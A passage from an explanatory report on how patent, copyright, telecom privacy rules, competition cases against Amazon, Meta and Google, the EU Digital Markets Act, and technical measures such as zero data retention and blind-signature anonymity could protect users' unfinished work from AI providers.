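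If the provider took the invention from her, she can ask the US Patent Office to start a derivation proceeding. She must have filed her own application, and must act within a year after the office publishes or grants the rival claim, whichever comes first. She then has to show that she had the complete invention and that it reached the person named as inventor on the earlier application. Her chat history would be strong evidence that she had the invention, and would show that the company received it, but not that the named inventor did. The first filer can also win by proving that they conceived the invention before hearing of hers, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in *Global Health Solutions v. Selner*. Nobody has tested what happens if the named inventor got the idea from a model trained on her chats.

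US law accepts only human inventors, so the provider may be unable to patent the salt if AI agents found it with almost no human contribution. The provider could still publish the result, which would block the chemist's patent if she had not already filed. US law makes an exception if the provider got the invention from her, directly or indirectly, but she would again have to prove that.

Golan and colleagues' best advice is to file a provisional patent application before using AI to refine an invention. This cheap first filing secures a filing date for a year. It protects only what it describes, so the chemist could secure her salt and dose but not an improvement she had not yet worked out with the assistant. It does not help the mathematician, because nobody can patent a theorem, and it offers little to a founder whose idea is mainly a way of doing business.

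Copyright covers the wording of all three users' drafts but not the ideas in them. A provider would infringe the mathematician's copyright by publishing her proof word for word, but not by rewriting it in its own words. Copyright protects the software firm more because its code is itself text, though a rival may still write different code that does the same job. In the US, owners generally have to register a work before suing over it, and Trinidad's copyright claim failed because she had not registered anything.

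## How have cloud and telephone companies handled rivals' data?

Companies served their rivals long before AI assistants existed. Netflix rents computers from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, although Amazon's Prime Video competes with it for viewers. A telephone company that loses a customer to a rival has to help transfer the customer's number. Cloud companies mostly handle this conflict of interest through contracts, while US telephone companies also have to obey a statute.

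### What Amazon can see of Netflix

Netflix began moving to AWS in 2008 and finished in January 2016. Amazon added streaming video to its Prime subscription in 2011, so for most of the move Netflix was becoming more dependent on a direct competitor. Netflix delivers video to viewers through its own network but runs much of the rest of its service, including recommendations, on AWS.

AWS holds two kinds of information about Netflix. The first is customer content, which is whatever Netflix stores or processes there, such as code and viewing histories. In its customer agreement, AWS promises not to access or use this content except to provide the service or comply with the law. The second is usage records, which show how many machines Netflix rents, when, where and for which services. AWS has to use these records to send bills and plan capacity.

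Amazon can see from usage records which of its cloud customers are growing, though not how Netflix chooses its recommendations. If a start-up's cloud bill rises from $10,000 to $100,000 a month within a year (invented figures), Amazon may know that demand for the start-up's product is growing quickly before any investor does. Seeing Netflix's growth this way matters less, since Netflix publishes its revenue every quarter.

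In October 2020 the Democratic staff of the US House antitrust subcommittee published a report on Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. The staff saw a potential conflict of interest in Amazon Web Services (AWS), because it supplies essential computing to businesses that Amazon competes with. Software companies had complained that AWS could see which products were gaining users on its machines and then sell its own versions. The *New York Times* had reported similar accusations in December 2019.

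Amazon rejected claims that AWS used customers' private usage records to decide which products to build. AWS says it leaves customers' content alone and that about 90% of what it builds comes from customers' requests. That doesn't fully answer the complaint, since customers may be requesting a cheaper version of another customer's product. But the critics' evidence was also limited. It showed that AWS launched competing products after other companies had made them popular, not that private usage records guided its choices. The evidence about Amazon's use of sellers' data in its online marketplace is much stronger, and competition authorities acted on it.

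### Copying software that was already public

The best-known dispute over an AWS product was about Elasticsearch, a program for searching large collections of data. It involved no secrets, because Elastic, the company that develops the program, had published the code under a licence that let anyone use it or sell it as a service. In 2015 AWS started selling a version that it installed and ran for customers.

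Elastic sued AWS in 2019 over the use of its Elasticsearch trademark. In 2021 it changed the software's licence so that cloud companies could no longer freely sell new versions as a service. AWS took the last version under the old licence, developed it separately and renamed it OpenSearch. The companies settled the trademark case in 2022.

AWS could have chosen Elasticsearch without looking at any customer's account, because the program's code and popularity were both public. Elastic's grievance was that a much larger company profited from work Elastic had given away. Elastic could respond by changing the licence for future versions. A software firm that shows unreleased code to an AI assistant hasn't given that code away, and it can't change the terms after the provider has received it.

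### Retailers that stayed away

Some of Amazon's retail competitors tried to keep their data off AWS without waiting for proof of misuse. In 2017 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Walmart had told some technology suppliers not to run their services for Walmart on AWS. Walmart said it preferred not to have its most sensitive data on a competitor's platform. Amazon called such tactics bad for business and customers.

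The supermarket chain Kroger also favoured other cloud companies, but a Kroger executive said this was to avoid helping Amazon's cloud business grow. So these decisions are weak evidence that anyone had misused data, but they do show that large customers will choose other providers to avoid a conflict of interest, and will make their suppliers do the same.

Retailers could do this fairly easily because Microsoft and Google sold similar cloud services and neither ran supermarkets. The software firm has a harder choice, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell coding tools. It would have to use a smaller provider or run an open-weight model itself.

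### The telephone rule

Congress added section 222 to the Communications Act in 1996, in the law that opened local telephone service to competition. Under the U.S. Code's *Privacy of customer information*, a carrier that receives another carrier's proprietary information in order to provide a telecommunications service may use it only for that purpose and "shall not use such information for its own marketing efforts". A carrier that complains doesn't have to prove the information was a trade secret.

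A separate part of section 222 protects ordinary customers. Unless the customer agrees or the law requires otherwise, a carrier may use that customer's identifiable records only to provide the service they came from, or something necessary to it. Carriers may also use the records to send bills and prevent fraud. The protected records include the type, destination, location and amount of use. Cloud contracts protect this kind of usage information least.

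Carriers may use aggregate data for other purposes after removing customers' identities and characteristics. But a local telephone company that does this must offer the same data to others on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, enforced the rule about rivals' information against Verizon. The FCC's *Bright House Networks, LLC v. Verizon California, Inc* (2008) describes what Verizon did:

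1. A customer decided to leave Verizon for a cable company and keep the same number. The cable company's carrier had to send Verizon a transfer request with the customer's name and the date of the switch.
2. From about the summer of 2007, Verizon used these requests to make regular lists of departing customers. It kept only those who were moving to rivals with their own networks.
3. Verizon contacted these customers before the new service began, sometimes within 24 hours of receiving the request. It offered discounts and gift cards if they stayed.
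4. If a customer accepted, Verizon cancelled the transfer.

Three cable companies complained about Verizon in February 2008. The FCC's enforcement staff recommended rejecting their claim under this rule, but in June the commissioners ruled for them and ordered Verizon to stop immediately. Verizon had argued that its own customer's cancellation was Verizon's information. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *Verizon California, Inc. v. FCC* (2009). The court reasoned that Verizon already knew the customer's name and number, but the news that a rival had won the customer belonged to the rival, which disclosed it only because it had to.

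The FCC's lawyers called the danger a "two-masters problem", because Verizon was supposed to complete the transfer promptly for its rival but gained if the transfer never happened. The court accepted that removing this conflict was a substantial public interest, even though Verizon had submitted a study claiming that its offers would benefit customers by $75–79 million over five years. The FCC didn't have to show that Verizon had deliberately delayed transfers, and both sides agreed that it had no practice of doing so.

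The case took just over four months from complaint to order, partly because Verizon's conduct was easy to see. Customers received the offers, and Verizon agreed to a joint statement of many of the facts. If an AI provider used the chemist's sessions to decide which battery additives to test, nobody outside the company would receive anything that revealed it.

The FCC has also used section 222 to punish carriers for mishandling customers' data. In 2024 it fined AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint a total of about $196 million over location data they had supplied to companies that resold it. The carriers argued they were entitled to a jury trial. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's system of fines 8–1, but only because the fines aren't binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). A carrier can refuse to pay, and the Department of Justice then has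 to prove the case to a jury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026) notes that the FCC's orders therefore have limited legal effect.

### What a similar rule would mean for an AI provider

Section 222 doesn't cover AI assistants, because they aren't telecommunications services. Dinneen and Vagle cite it as a precedent for a new duty that would bar AI providers from exploiting information derived from a customer's use without express consent. The table applies the wording of section 222 to an AI provider and the software firm from earlier sections.

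| What the provider does | Likely result under a copy of section 222 |
| --- | --- |
| Uses the firm's code to plan a rival product | Forbidden without the firm's agreement |
| Launches a product because the firm's usage has tripled | Forbidden without the firm's agreement |
| Checks the firm's requests for abuse | Allowed |
| Chooses a market from counts across thousands of firms | Allowed, but it might have to offer the counts to others |
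| Trains the same assistant on the firm's sessions | Unclear, since the provider could call this part of providing the service |

The duty to share aggregate data would both help and hurt users. If a provider had to offer its counts to everyone, it would no longer be the only company to know that work on electrolyte additives had doubled, but the chemist's other competitors would know it too.

The last row describes the most serious weakness. A carrier doesn't need to learn from a customer's calls to connect the next one, so Congress had no reason to distinguish between providing a service and improving it. A law for AI providers would have to say whether training counts as part of the service. The rest of the law would have to be clear too, because courts now defer less to regulators' interpretations. In the Verizon case, the judges admitted that the most natural first reading of the rule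 favoured Verizon, but they upheld the FCC's reading under a doctrine of deference to agencies, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024.

Ramzanali and Rajan also borrow from telephone regulation, but they propose a different rule, a neutrality requirement that would make AI providers treat similar customers equally in access, speed, price and quality. This rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. But a provider could treat its customers equally and still learn from all of them. Ramzanali and Rajan list copycat products built with customer data as a separate harm that may need additional rules.

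### The FTC's warning and its study of cloud partnerships

On January 9, 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned "model-as-a-service" companies that existing law applies to them (Crowell & Moring, *Need A Reminder About AI Privacy Compliance*, 2024). These companies host AI models for other people and businesses to use. The FTC pointed out that customers may reveal internal documents to a provider, which may also infer a customer's size and growth from that customer's API traffic.

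According to the FTC, a company may break the law if it trains on customers' data, "directly or through workarounds", after promising not to. A customer could point to the word "workarounds" if a provider had turned the customer's material into summaries or test questions. The FTC also warned that a provider could break the law by leaving out facts that would affect whether a customer buys, and that taking business customers' competitively significant information might be an unfair method of competition.

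The warning explains how the FTC's staff read existing law and creates no new duty. It is most useful to business customers, who have a promise to enforce. The mathematician with a consumer account would find it harder to call training deceptive if the terms openly allowed it and she hadn't opted out.

A year later, FTC staff published the results of a study of three partnerships, between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. In these partnerships the AI providers are themselves customers of companies that develop competing models. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) draws on internal documents that the companies had to hand over, though the published version hides many names and details. The staff found that:

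- At least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them.
- At least one could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends.
- At least one partnership placed employees of one company inside the other. One company called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.
- One cloud company described its partnership as a kind of crystal ball that showed what computing AI would need in future years.

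Information could also flow from cloud companies to AI developers. At least one developer sought, or planned to seek, training data from its cloud partner's own products.

Much of this sharing was agreed as part of the deal. The cloud companies had invested billions of dollars in their partners, and some contracts required those partners to share information. The study is therefore poor evidence that cloud companies secretly take customers' data. It also did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

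But the cloud companies also gained information by running platforms on which many developers sell models. At least one had figures on how often customers used its own models compared with other developers' models, and it used them to make business decisions. This is better evidence than the accusations about AWS and software start-ups because it comes from a company's own documents, but it doesn't show that the company copied a particular model. FTC staff left open whether cloud companies were using such figures to decide which models to build.

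If the software firm reaches Claude through a cloud platform, the platform's owner may learn how heavily the firm uses Claude, even if only Anthropic's model needs to process the code. The owner may also learn how heavily customers use models from developers with which it has no special partnership. In May 2024 Microsoft had nearly 1,700 models in its catalogue.

The FTC doesn't appear to have withdrawn either document. The January 2024 warning and the announcement of the staff study were both still on its website in July 2026. After its leadership changed in 2025, the agency did remove four years of business guidance posts that March, according to Common Dreams, and later at least three posts on AI, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*. The January 2024 warning is not among the posts named there or in Raw Story's *Trump admin raises 'serious concerns' with latest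 mass scrubbing of gov sites*. It is unclear whether the agency would act on either document. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (August 2025) called the significance of the partnership study uncertain.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AWS can store Netflix's files without reading them, and Netflix can encrypt them with keys that AWS doesn't hold. AWS can therefore largely keep a promise to leave the content alone by not opening the files. An AI provider, however, has to run a mathematician's proof through a model to answer her question. It may also run the proof through safety filters that judge what the text is about, which is part of the work of finding out what she knows.

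By 2020, the terms of Amazon Web Services (AWS) allowed it to use what customers sent to several of its AI services, including speech transcription and translation, to improve its AI unless the customer opted out. AWS did not have this permission for files that customers merely stored.

A cloud host also learns little about a customer's business from running the customer's software. Running Netflix's recommendation program doesn't make AWS better at recommending films. To learn from the program, Amazon's engineers would have to open the files and work out how they function, which Amazon has promised not to do. An AI provider's users, by contrast, explain their work in plain language, and the provider can train a model on those explanations without any engineer studying them.

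Telephone companies are a closer comparison in this respect. They have long been able to listen to the conversations they carry, and US wiretap law, rather than encryption, mainly stopped them. But those conversations are between other people, whereas the chemist is talking to the provider's own product. A rule against listening in can't protect her, because the provider has to receive her message to answer it. The rule would have to limit what the provider does with the message afterwards, as section 222 did for Verizon, which was also the intended recipient of its rivals' requests.

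## What did the competition cases against Amazon, Meta and Google decide?

Competition authorities have brought two kinds of case against platforms that compete with their own customers. Some cases concern self-preferencing, in which a platform favours its own products over those of businesses that depend on it. A platform can do this without seeing its customers' private data. Other cases concern platforms using customers' private data to compete with them, which is much closer to the problem of an AI provider that sees unfinished work.

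Google Shopping is the best-known self-preferencing case. In 2017 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined Google €2.42 billion for putting its own price-comparison service at the top of search results and pushing rival services down. On average, even the highest-ranked rival appeared only on page four. A court upheld the decision in 2021 because Google had treated rivals' results "less favourably than those from its own" (quoted in Ramzanali and Rajan). Google lost its final appeal in September 2024. An AI provider would be doing something similar if its chatbot recommended the provider's own coding tool to everyone who asked for one. That could reduce the software firm's sales, but it wouldn't reveal the firm's code.

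### How sellers' data reached Amazon's retail business

The European Commission's Amazon decision, *Cases AT.40462* (2022), describes how information passed from Amazon's marketplace for outside sellers to Amazon's own retail business. The marketplace recorded each seller's sales, revenue, shipments, refunds and visits to product pages, and stored these figures in central data systems that served both businesses. Software combined the figures by product, brand or category, and other software used the totals to make retail decisions, mostly without a person looking at any particular seller.

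The last column of the table suggests comparable decisions at an AI provider. These are hypothetical.

| Amazon's decision | What sellers' data added | Comparable decision at an AI provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start or stop selling a product | Demand and likely profit, before Amazon took any risk | Which product to build or problem to attack |
| Set a price | How the price would compare with sellers' offers | What to charge for a rival product |
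| Order stock | Better forecasts, especially for new products | How much computing to give a project |
| Recruit suppliers | Which sellers and manufacturers already did well | Which customer to hire or buy |

Amazon used the last of these to recruit hundreds of sellers a year on each of its European sites. These sellers became Amazon's suppliers and stopped selling to shoppers directly.

Amazon's internal policy allowed employees to use confidential information about sellers only as far as their jobs required. But every employee in the retail and marketplace businesses technically had access to the central system that held individual sellers' figures, and Amazon didn't share the policy with sellers.

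The sellers had also agreed to terms that gave Amazon broad rights over the data they supplied and ownership of the transaction data, with no limit on commercial use, but the Commission still objected. Competition law can therefore forbid a use that the customer has accepted, which contract law usually can't. That would help the mathematician with a consumer account, whose main problem is that she agreed to the provider's terms.

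### The objections and Amazon's promise

In November 2020 the Commission set out its preliminary view that Amazon had broken EU law. It considered Amazon dominant in marketplace services in Germany and France, with at least half of each market since 2016. Other retailers lose money when they guess wrong about what will sell, and the Commission argued that Amazon avoided some of that risk by using its competitors' results.

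The European Commission supported this with figures showing that, in categories such as laptops and small appliances, Amazon typically made 50–90% of the sales while offering only 2–15% of the products. These figures are consistent with an advantage from private data but don't prove one, because a skilled retailer could also pick popular products from public best-seller lists. The Commission's objections excluded any data that sellers could get for themselves.

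Amazon disagreed with the objections but offered commitments in July 2022. The Commission made a revised version binding on December 20. The commitments bar Amazon from using sellers' non-public data for its own retail operations that compete with those sellers. The ban applies to employees and automated systems and covers aggregated and anonymised data as well as individual records.

Amazon's promise is stronger than the terms of standard AI contracts. An AI provider bound by the same promise could not avoid it by removing the chemist's name from her chats or turning them into statistics. But the promise covers only competing uses, so Amazon can still use the data to run the marketplace.

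Some of the 25 organisations and people who commented on Amazon's offer wanted technical separation of the data. The Commission instead required controls to audit and monitor the retail business's access to it. An independent trustee checks compliance and receives complaints from sellers. The data commitment lasts five and a half years, until about June 2028. For each day of non-compliance, Amazon would owe 5% of its average daily turnover, or about $87 million based on its 2024 revenue. Alternatively, the Commission could fine Amazon up to 10% of its annual turnover without proving a breach of competition law, according to EUbusiness.

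The decision doesn't establish that Amazon broke the law, because under this procedure the Commission reached no final conclusion on any of its concerns. The Commission also didn't weigh possible benefits to shoppers, and no court tested its theory about data. Ramzanali and Rajan nonetheless cite the decision as a finding that Amazon gave its own offers unfair visibility.

### Meta's terms as an offence

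The Commission did find an infringement in its case against Meta, which runs the classified-ads service Facebook Marketplace. Rival services advertise on Facebook because, in Alessi's (2026) account of the Commission's reasoning, advertisers there have no real alternative. Their advertising generates data for Meta, their competitor.

The European Commission's *Commission fines Meta €797.72 million over abusive practices benefitting Facebook Marketplace* (2024) announced a fine for two abuses. Meta had tied Marketplace to its social network, so that Facebook users saw it whether they wanted to or not. It had also imposed unfair terms on rival services, and those terms let Meta use their advertising data to benefit Marketplace.

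Meta's *Our Response to the European Commission’s Decision on Facebook Marketplace* (2024) objects that the decision says only that Meta "could" use advertisers' data, and denies that it did. Wolters Kluwer's legal analysis, *Facebook Marketplace*, reads the Commission as saying that Meta did use the data. But the abuse was imposing the terms, so the Commission seems not to have needed to trace a particular advertiser's data into a Marketplace feature.

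This approach would suit AI users, who can rarely prove what a provider did with their work but can easily show what its terms allow. Bangkok Post's *Meta fights €798m EU fine over Facebook Marketplace power* reports that Meta has challenged the fine in court, so the theory could still be rejected.

Both cases also depended on dominance. Brookings quotes estimates by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic had 40% of the business market for general-purpose models at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. EU authorities normally presume dominance at 50% and rarely find it below 40%. OpenAI may be closer to dominance in consumer chatbots. But these rules wouldn't stop a company with 5% of the market from learning a user's idea and publishing it first.

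Each case took about three years and five months from the opening of the investigation to the decision, whereas OpenAI's agents needed about 88 hours for Navier–Stokes.

### What Amazon and Meta promised in Britain

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) obtained similar promises from both companies. The CMA's *Decision to accept binding commitments under the Competition Act 1998 from Amazon* (2023) repeats the EU ban on using sellers' data. Sellers had complained that Amazon watched which of their products succeeded, approached their suppliers and demanded discounts by citing the prices the sellers paid.

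A monitoring trustee appoints a technical expert and reports to the CMA every six months. The trustee can examine Amazon's databases and algorithms as far as its work requires. Amazon must tell the trustee about a breach within seven days of learning of it. The arrangement lasts until June 20, 2028. Like the Commission, the CMA made no finding that Amazon had broken the law.

The ban doesn't cover data that Amazon gives to sellers for free, in a usable form and on equal terms. That exception would work badly for unfinished ideas. Sharing sales statistics may help every seller, but the chemist would lose her advantage if every battery company learned about her salt.

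Meta's British promise is weaker than Amazon's, which protects sellers without requiring them to do anything or give anything up. The CMA accepted technical systems that keep competitors' advertising data out of the operation and design of Marketplace, but only for advertisers who opt out or whom Meta opts out automatically. Under the CMA's *Decision to accept a variation of commitments*, advertisers who choose to opt out can't advertise on Marketplace, though they can still advertise elsewhere on Meta's services.

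### Article 6(2) of the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act now sets a general EU rule against this use of data by very large digital companies, known as gatekeepers. Under article 6(2), a gatekeeper may not compete with its business users by using non-public data that they provide or generate on its main services. The ban covers aggregated data and anything the gatekeeper can infer from those users' commercial activity. The Commission doesn't have to prove dominance or harm to competition, and it can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

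The Commission proposed the Act's ban in December 2020, a month after its objections to Amazon and well before Amazon offered any commitment. Dinneen and Vagle write that the Act codified Amazon's commitment, which nearly reverses the order. Digital Watch's *Amazon made public commitments to change behaviours concerning non-public seller data* describes the offer as early compliance with the Act. The ban will still apply to Amazon's marketplace after the commitment ends in 2028.

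The rule covers only services that the Commission has designated, and each must belong to a type listed in the Act. The list includes virtual assistants and cloud computing but doesn't name chatbots or general-purpose models. Dinneen and Vagle say that AI services aren't on the list, but ChatGPT might count as a virtual assistant when it searches a user's email or runs a connected app. The Act defines a virtual assistant as software that handles questions or tasks and, in response, gives access to other services or controls devices.

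The Commission designated no virtual assistant or cloud service in its first round in September 2023. In November 2025 it began investigating whether to designate Amazon Web Services and Microsoft's Azure, aiming to finish in about a year. Designation would limit what Amazon and Microsoft could do with their cloud customers' data, but it wouldn't directly bind OpenAI or Anthropic. When Britain's CMA brought Google's search business under its new digital rules in October 2025, it similarly left out the Gemini assistant, though it included the AI summaries in search results.

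AI providers could themselves benefit from a rule for cloud companies. Shishene Jing, who worked on the FTC's study of AI partnerships, points to Anthropic's $45 billion agreement to rent computing from its competitor SpaceX. Jing says a computing supplier can learn how heavily a customer uses the machines, when it trains models and what its research priorities are. SpaceX could therefore learn about Anthropic's plans, much as Anthropic could learn about those of the software firm that uses Claude.

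Designating an AI assistant could be difficult even if it fits one of the types. In June 2026 the EU's General Court annulled the designation of Facebook Marketplace, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026). The European Audiovisual Observatory's *General Court partially annuls Meta’s designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA* explains that the Commission hadn't adequately shown that Marketplace was an important gateway between businesses and their customers, partly because Meta had changed the service and the Commission's way of identifying business users no longer worked. The ruling had little immediate effect, since the Commission had already withdrawn the designation in 2025. But the Commission would find it harder to identify business users of ChatGPT, where one account may serve for homework, hobbies and product design.

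The Act also defines a business user narrowly, as someone who uses the service commercially or professionally in the course of supplying goods or services to others. The software firm would probably qualify, but the mathematician probably wouldn't, and the founder has nothing to supply yet. So even if the Commission designated an AI assistant, article 6(2) would protect established businesses better than people who have only an unfinished idea.

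### Why US antitrust law rarely helps

In the United States, section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits companies from gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals. It doesn't prohibit them from imposing harsh terms on their customers or entering their customers' markets. Even a monopolist may usually refuse to serve a rival. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Verizon had broken the Sherman Act by giving rivals poor access to its network. Verizon later lost the dispute over departing telephone customers because Congress had written a separate rule for carriers.

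Jing describes a narrow exception that applies when a monopolist gives up profitable business and only a wish to harm competitors can explain it. This might help a customer whose provider cut it off for that reason alone, but not one whose provider kept serving it and learned from its data.

The US government's main antitrust case against Amazon is unlikely to settle whether a platform may use its customers' data to compete with them. The FTC and a group of states sued in September 2023, accusing Amazon of punishing sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere and of pressing sellers to use its delivery service. Their main claims aren't based on Amazon's use of sellers' private data, so the FTC could win everything it asked for without settling that question. The judge let most of the case go ahead in 2024, and the court later set a trial for February 2027.

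Dinneen and Vagle argue that competition law gives an AI customer little protection either before or after its provider becomes a competitor. Suppose a provider makes a software firm accept training on its code as a condition of access. The provider isn't yet in the firm's market, so the firm can't complain of unfair competition, and exploiting a customer isn't an offence under the Sherman Act. If the provider launches a similar product a year later, the two compete, but courts see a new product as more choice for buyers. The firm would have a claim only in unusual cases, for example if the provider was likely to monopolise the firm's market or had used its terms to lock out other AI providers.

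This is broadly right, although the two stages often overlap. Anthropic, for example, was already competing with Cursor by selling Claude Code while it supplied Cursor. If it had demanded Cursor's data then, Cursor could have complained that a competitor was extracting it. Dinneen and Vagle accept that this would strengthen a claim. But Cursor would still have had to show that Anthropic was likely to monopolise coding tools, and in early 2026 three companies had roughly equal shares of that market.

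In 2007 a federal appeals court let the chip company Broadcom sue Qualcomm for allegedly gaining a monopoly by making a false promise to an industry standards body. By analogy, a provider might also break the Sherman Act if it became a monopolist by lying about how it used customers' data. The FTC can act against unfair methods of competition that fall short of a Sherman Act violation, and it has warned AI companies about taking business customers' sensitive information. But customers can't sue under the FTC Act themselves.

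These cases reflect a disagreement about whether using private data to enter a market is fair competition at all. The European Commission said that sellers tended to stop offering a product once Amazon began selling it, and treated this as a sign of harm. A US court would more likely ask whether shoppers got lower prices or better service. Studies of older platforms give each side some support, since entry sometimes discouraged outside firms and sometimes brought them new customers. Neither approach easily accounts for work that isn't sold, such as a theorem.

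Dinneen and Vagle therefore look beyond antitrust and suggest, among other measures, setting damages by statute for misuse of customers' data. A user who could prove misuse but not a financial loss, as the mathematician might, would then receive damages, and providers would have more to lose.

### Would a neutrality law cover data?

Brookings supports the neutrality rule that Ramzanali and Rajan propose. It doesn't want to ban providers from their customers' markets, because providers bring useful skills and resources to products such as coding tools. Ramzanali and Rajan's sample bill would stop a provider from unreasonably favouring its own products or companies it has invested in. The bill would also require providers to publish their prices and rules for refusing service, but not what they do with customers' data.

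Brookings itself raises the objection that customers can switch models, if necessary to cheap open-weight ones from China. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that even a short lead may be enough to harm a start-up. If one provider has the best model for six months, a start-up that loses access to it could fall behind before it can recover.

A neutrality rule could also force a provider to help a rival copy its model. The sample bill has exceptions for foreign adversaries, fraud and security threats, but none for an American developer that trains on the provider's outputs. Anthropic would have to argue that such a company isn't similar to its other customers. Courts would have to decide which customers are similar and which price differences are fair, a job the Supreme Court was reluctant to give them in *Trinko*. Brookings doubts that Congress will pass such a law in the current political climate.

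Brookings proposes only a rule against discrimination, which wouldn't limit the use of data. Ramzanali and Rajan's main text makes a similar proposal, but one clause of their sample bill would also forbid a company to use "nonpublic business information derived from a third-party app" to compete with that app. The clause closely follows the wording of the Open App Markets Act, an earlier bill about app stores, which may be why it protects apps and not ideas in general.

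This clause would protect a start-up whose legal assistant runs on Claude. It might protect the software firm, although the bill doesn't say whether a program counts as a third-party app merely because a model helped write it. It wouldn't protect the chemist's salt or the mathematician's lemma. The clause also depends on the provider's purpose, so a provider could say it trained on an app's data to improve its model for everyone and only later decided to compete.

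Brookings mentions the American Innovation and Choice Online Act as the kind of law that reform would need. The 2022 Senate version would also have stopped large platforms from using business users' non-public data to offer competing products. Ramzanali and Rajan think it would probably have covered AI models, but only after federal agencies had designated a provider's service. The full Senate never voted on the bill.

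A neutrality law without a data rule could lead customers to disclose more. A start-up that fears losing access has a reason to spread its work among several providers or keep some of it on its own machines. If the law guaranteed access, the start-up could more safely build everything on one provider's model, and that provider would see more of its plans.

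## Can technology keep the provider from seeing the work?

Contracts and laws restrict what a provider may do with the chemist's notes, but they leave the notes readable on the provider's machines. Technical measures can reduce what the provider can read. Some rely almost entirely on trusting the provider's word, while others keep the text from the provider completely. Stronger protection usually makes the assistant slower, weaker or more expensive.

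### Opting out and storing nothing

An opt-out setting is the weakest measure. It relies on the provider's own software to leave a user's chats out of training, which is only one of the five routes by which an idea could reach the provider's work. The provider still stores the chats, so the other four routes stay open.

Zero data retention removes the stored copy. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible API customers that the company won't keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, and that its staff can't review them. It makes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires the company to report. If OpenAI keeps the promise, nobody can later look up the software firm's code, add it to a training set, or get it from OpenAI through a hack or a court order.

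The customer has to trust the provider to delete the text and not to record anything about it first. While the model is answering, the text is in the memory of the provider's computers, where automatic safety checks also examine it. A provider could save a topic label or a count and still truthfully say that it hadn't kept the prompt. A service that stores nothing is also less convenient, because it can't reopen last week's conversation and the customer's software has to keep the history and send it again.

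OpenAI has never offered zero data retention on its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. But individuals can get something similar through an intermediary such as Duck.ai, a chatbot service from the search company DuckDuckGo that passes users' messages to models from several developers. DuckDuckGo says in *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?* that all of these providers have agreed to delete messages and replies immediately and not to train on them.

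OpenAI and Anthropic may still hold chats in short-term memory for up to an hour to reduce computation, and Anthropic may keep chats where the law requires it or to combat malicious use. Even so, the mathematician may be better protected as a Duck.ai subscriber using Claude Opus 5.5 than as a direct customer with a consumer account.

### Letting someone else run the model or hold the keys

A developer can let a cloud company run a copy of its model on the cloud company's machines. Customers then send their inputs to the cloud company, and the developer need not receive them. The strictest example is a defence contractor running Claude in a classified cloud. *I want the deal that the US government got* quotes Anthropic's explanation that in this arrangement its staff can't log in, and only the government and the cloud company can access the running system.

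An ordinary business may not get the same separation on a commercial cloud, so it would need to ask whether the cloud company passes anything back to the developer, such as requests flagged for abuse. The answer can depend on how the customer reaches the model. DuckDuckGo lists no retention exceptions for Anthropic's models when Microsoft's Azure cloud serves them as a backup, but it lists the two mentioned above when Anthropic serves them directly.

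If the separation holds, it closes the first four routes for the developer. But the cloud company can now see the work, and the largest cloud companies also sell AI products. A software firm that moves from OpenAI to Azure may hide its code from OpenAI, which makes Codex, but expose it to Microsoft, which owns GitHub Copilot. With Gemini on Google's cloud, the developer and the cloud provider are the same company.

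With customer-held keys, the provider stores the firm's conversations only in encrypted form, and the firm keeps the key. Software has to request the key each time it reads a conversation, and the firm can make the stored copies unreadable by refusing or withdrawing the key. In August 2026 OpenAI was developing such an option, under which its staff would have no copy of the key.

This largely prevents employees and internal search tools from browsing old conversations. It doesn't hide new ones, because a model can't ordinarily process encrypted text. Each time the firm asks a question, the provider's software handles readable text and could copy it. The firm therefore still has to trust that software, and it now also risks losing its history if it loses its key.

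### Hiding who is asking

Some services hide the user's identity instead of the text. The simplest kind, a relay, forwards messages to the provider after removing details such as the sender's internet address. Duck.ai does this, so its users' requests appear to come from DuckDuckGo. The user has to trust the relay's operator, who can see both who is asking and what they ask.

The Open Anonymity Project's *oa-chat* tries to remove that need for trust with blind signatures, which let a service approve an access ticket without seeing the ticket's number. In a toy version of the classic method, every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 33. The service signs a number by raising it to the 7th power, and anyone can check the signature by raising it to the 3rd power, which gives back the original number. Suppose the mathematician wants a signature on ticket number 5.

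1. She picks a secret number, 2, and multiplies her ticket by 2³, which is 8. That makes 40, which leaves a remainder of 7.
2. The service signs 7 and returns 28.
3. She divides 28 by her secret number and gets 14. This is a valid signature on her ticket, because 14³ leaves a remainder of 5.

The service has seen only 7 and 28. When somebody later presents ticket 5 with signature 14, the service can tell that the ticket is genuine but not who it was signed for. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. In oa-chat, a user exchanges a ticket for a temporary access key for one session, so a provider that receives 100 sessions can't tell from the keys whether they came from 100 people or one.

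The text of a conversation may identify the user even on an anonymous service. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) used real conversations to test whether a provider could recognise users who had switched to such a service. They treated each user's earlier conversations as identified and the most recent quarter of the data as anonymous. They then used software to turn every conversation into a list of numbers representing its content, and compared each anonymous conversation with the identified ones.

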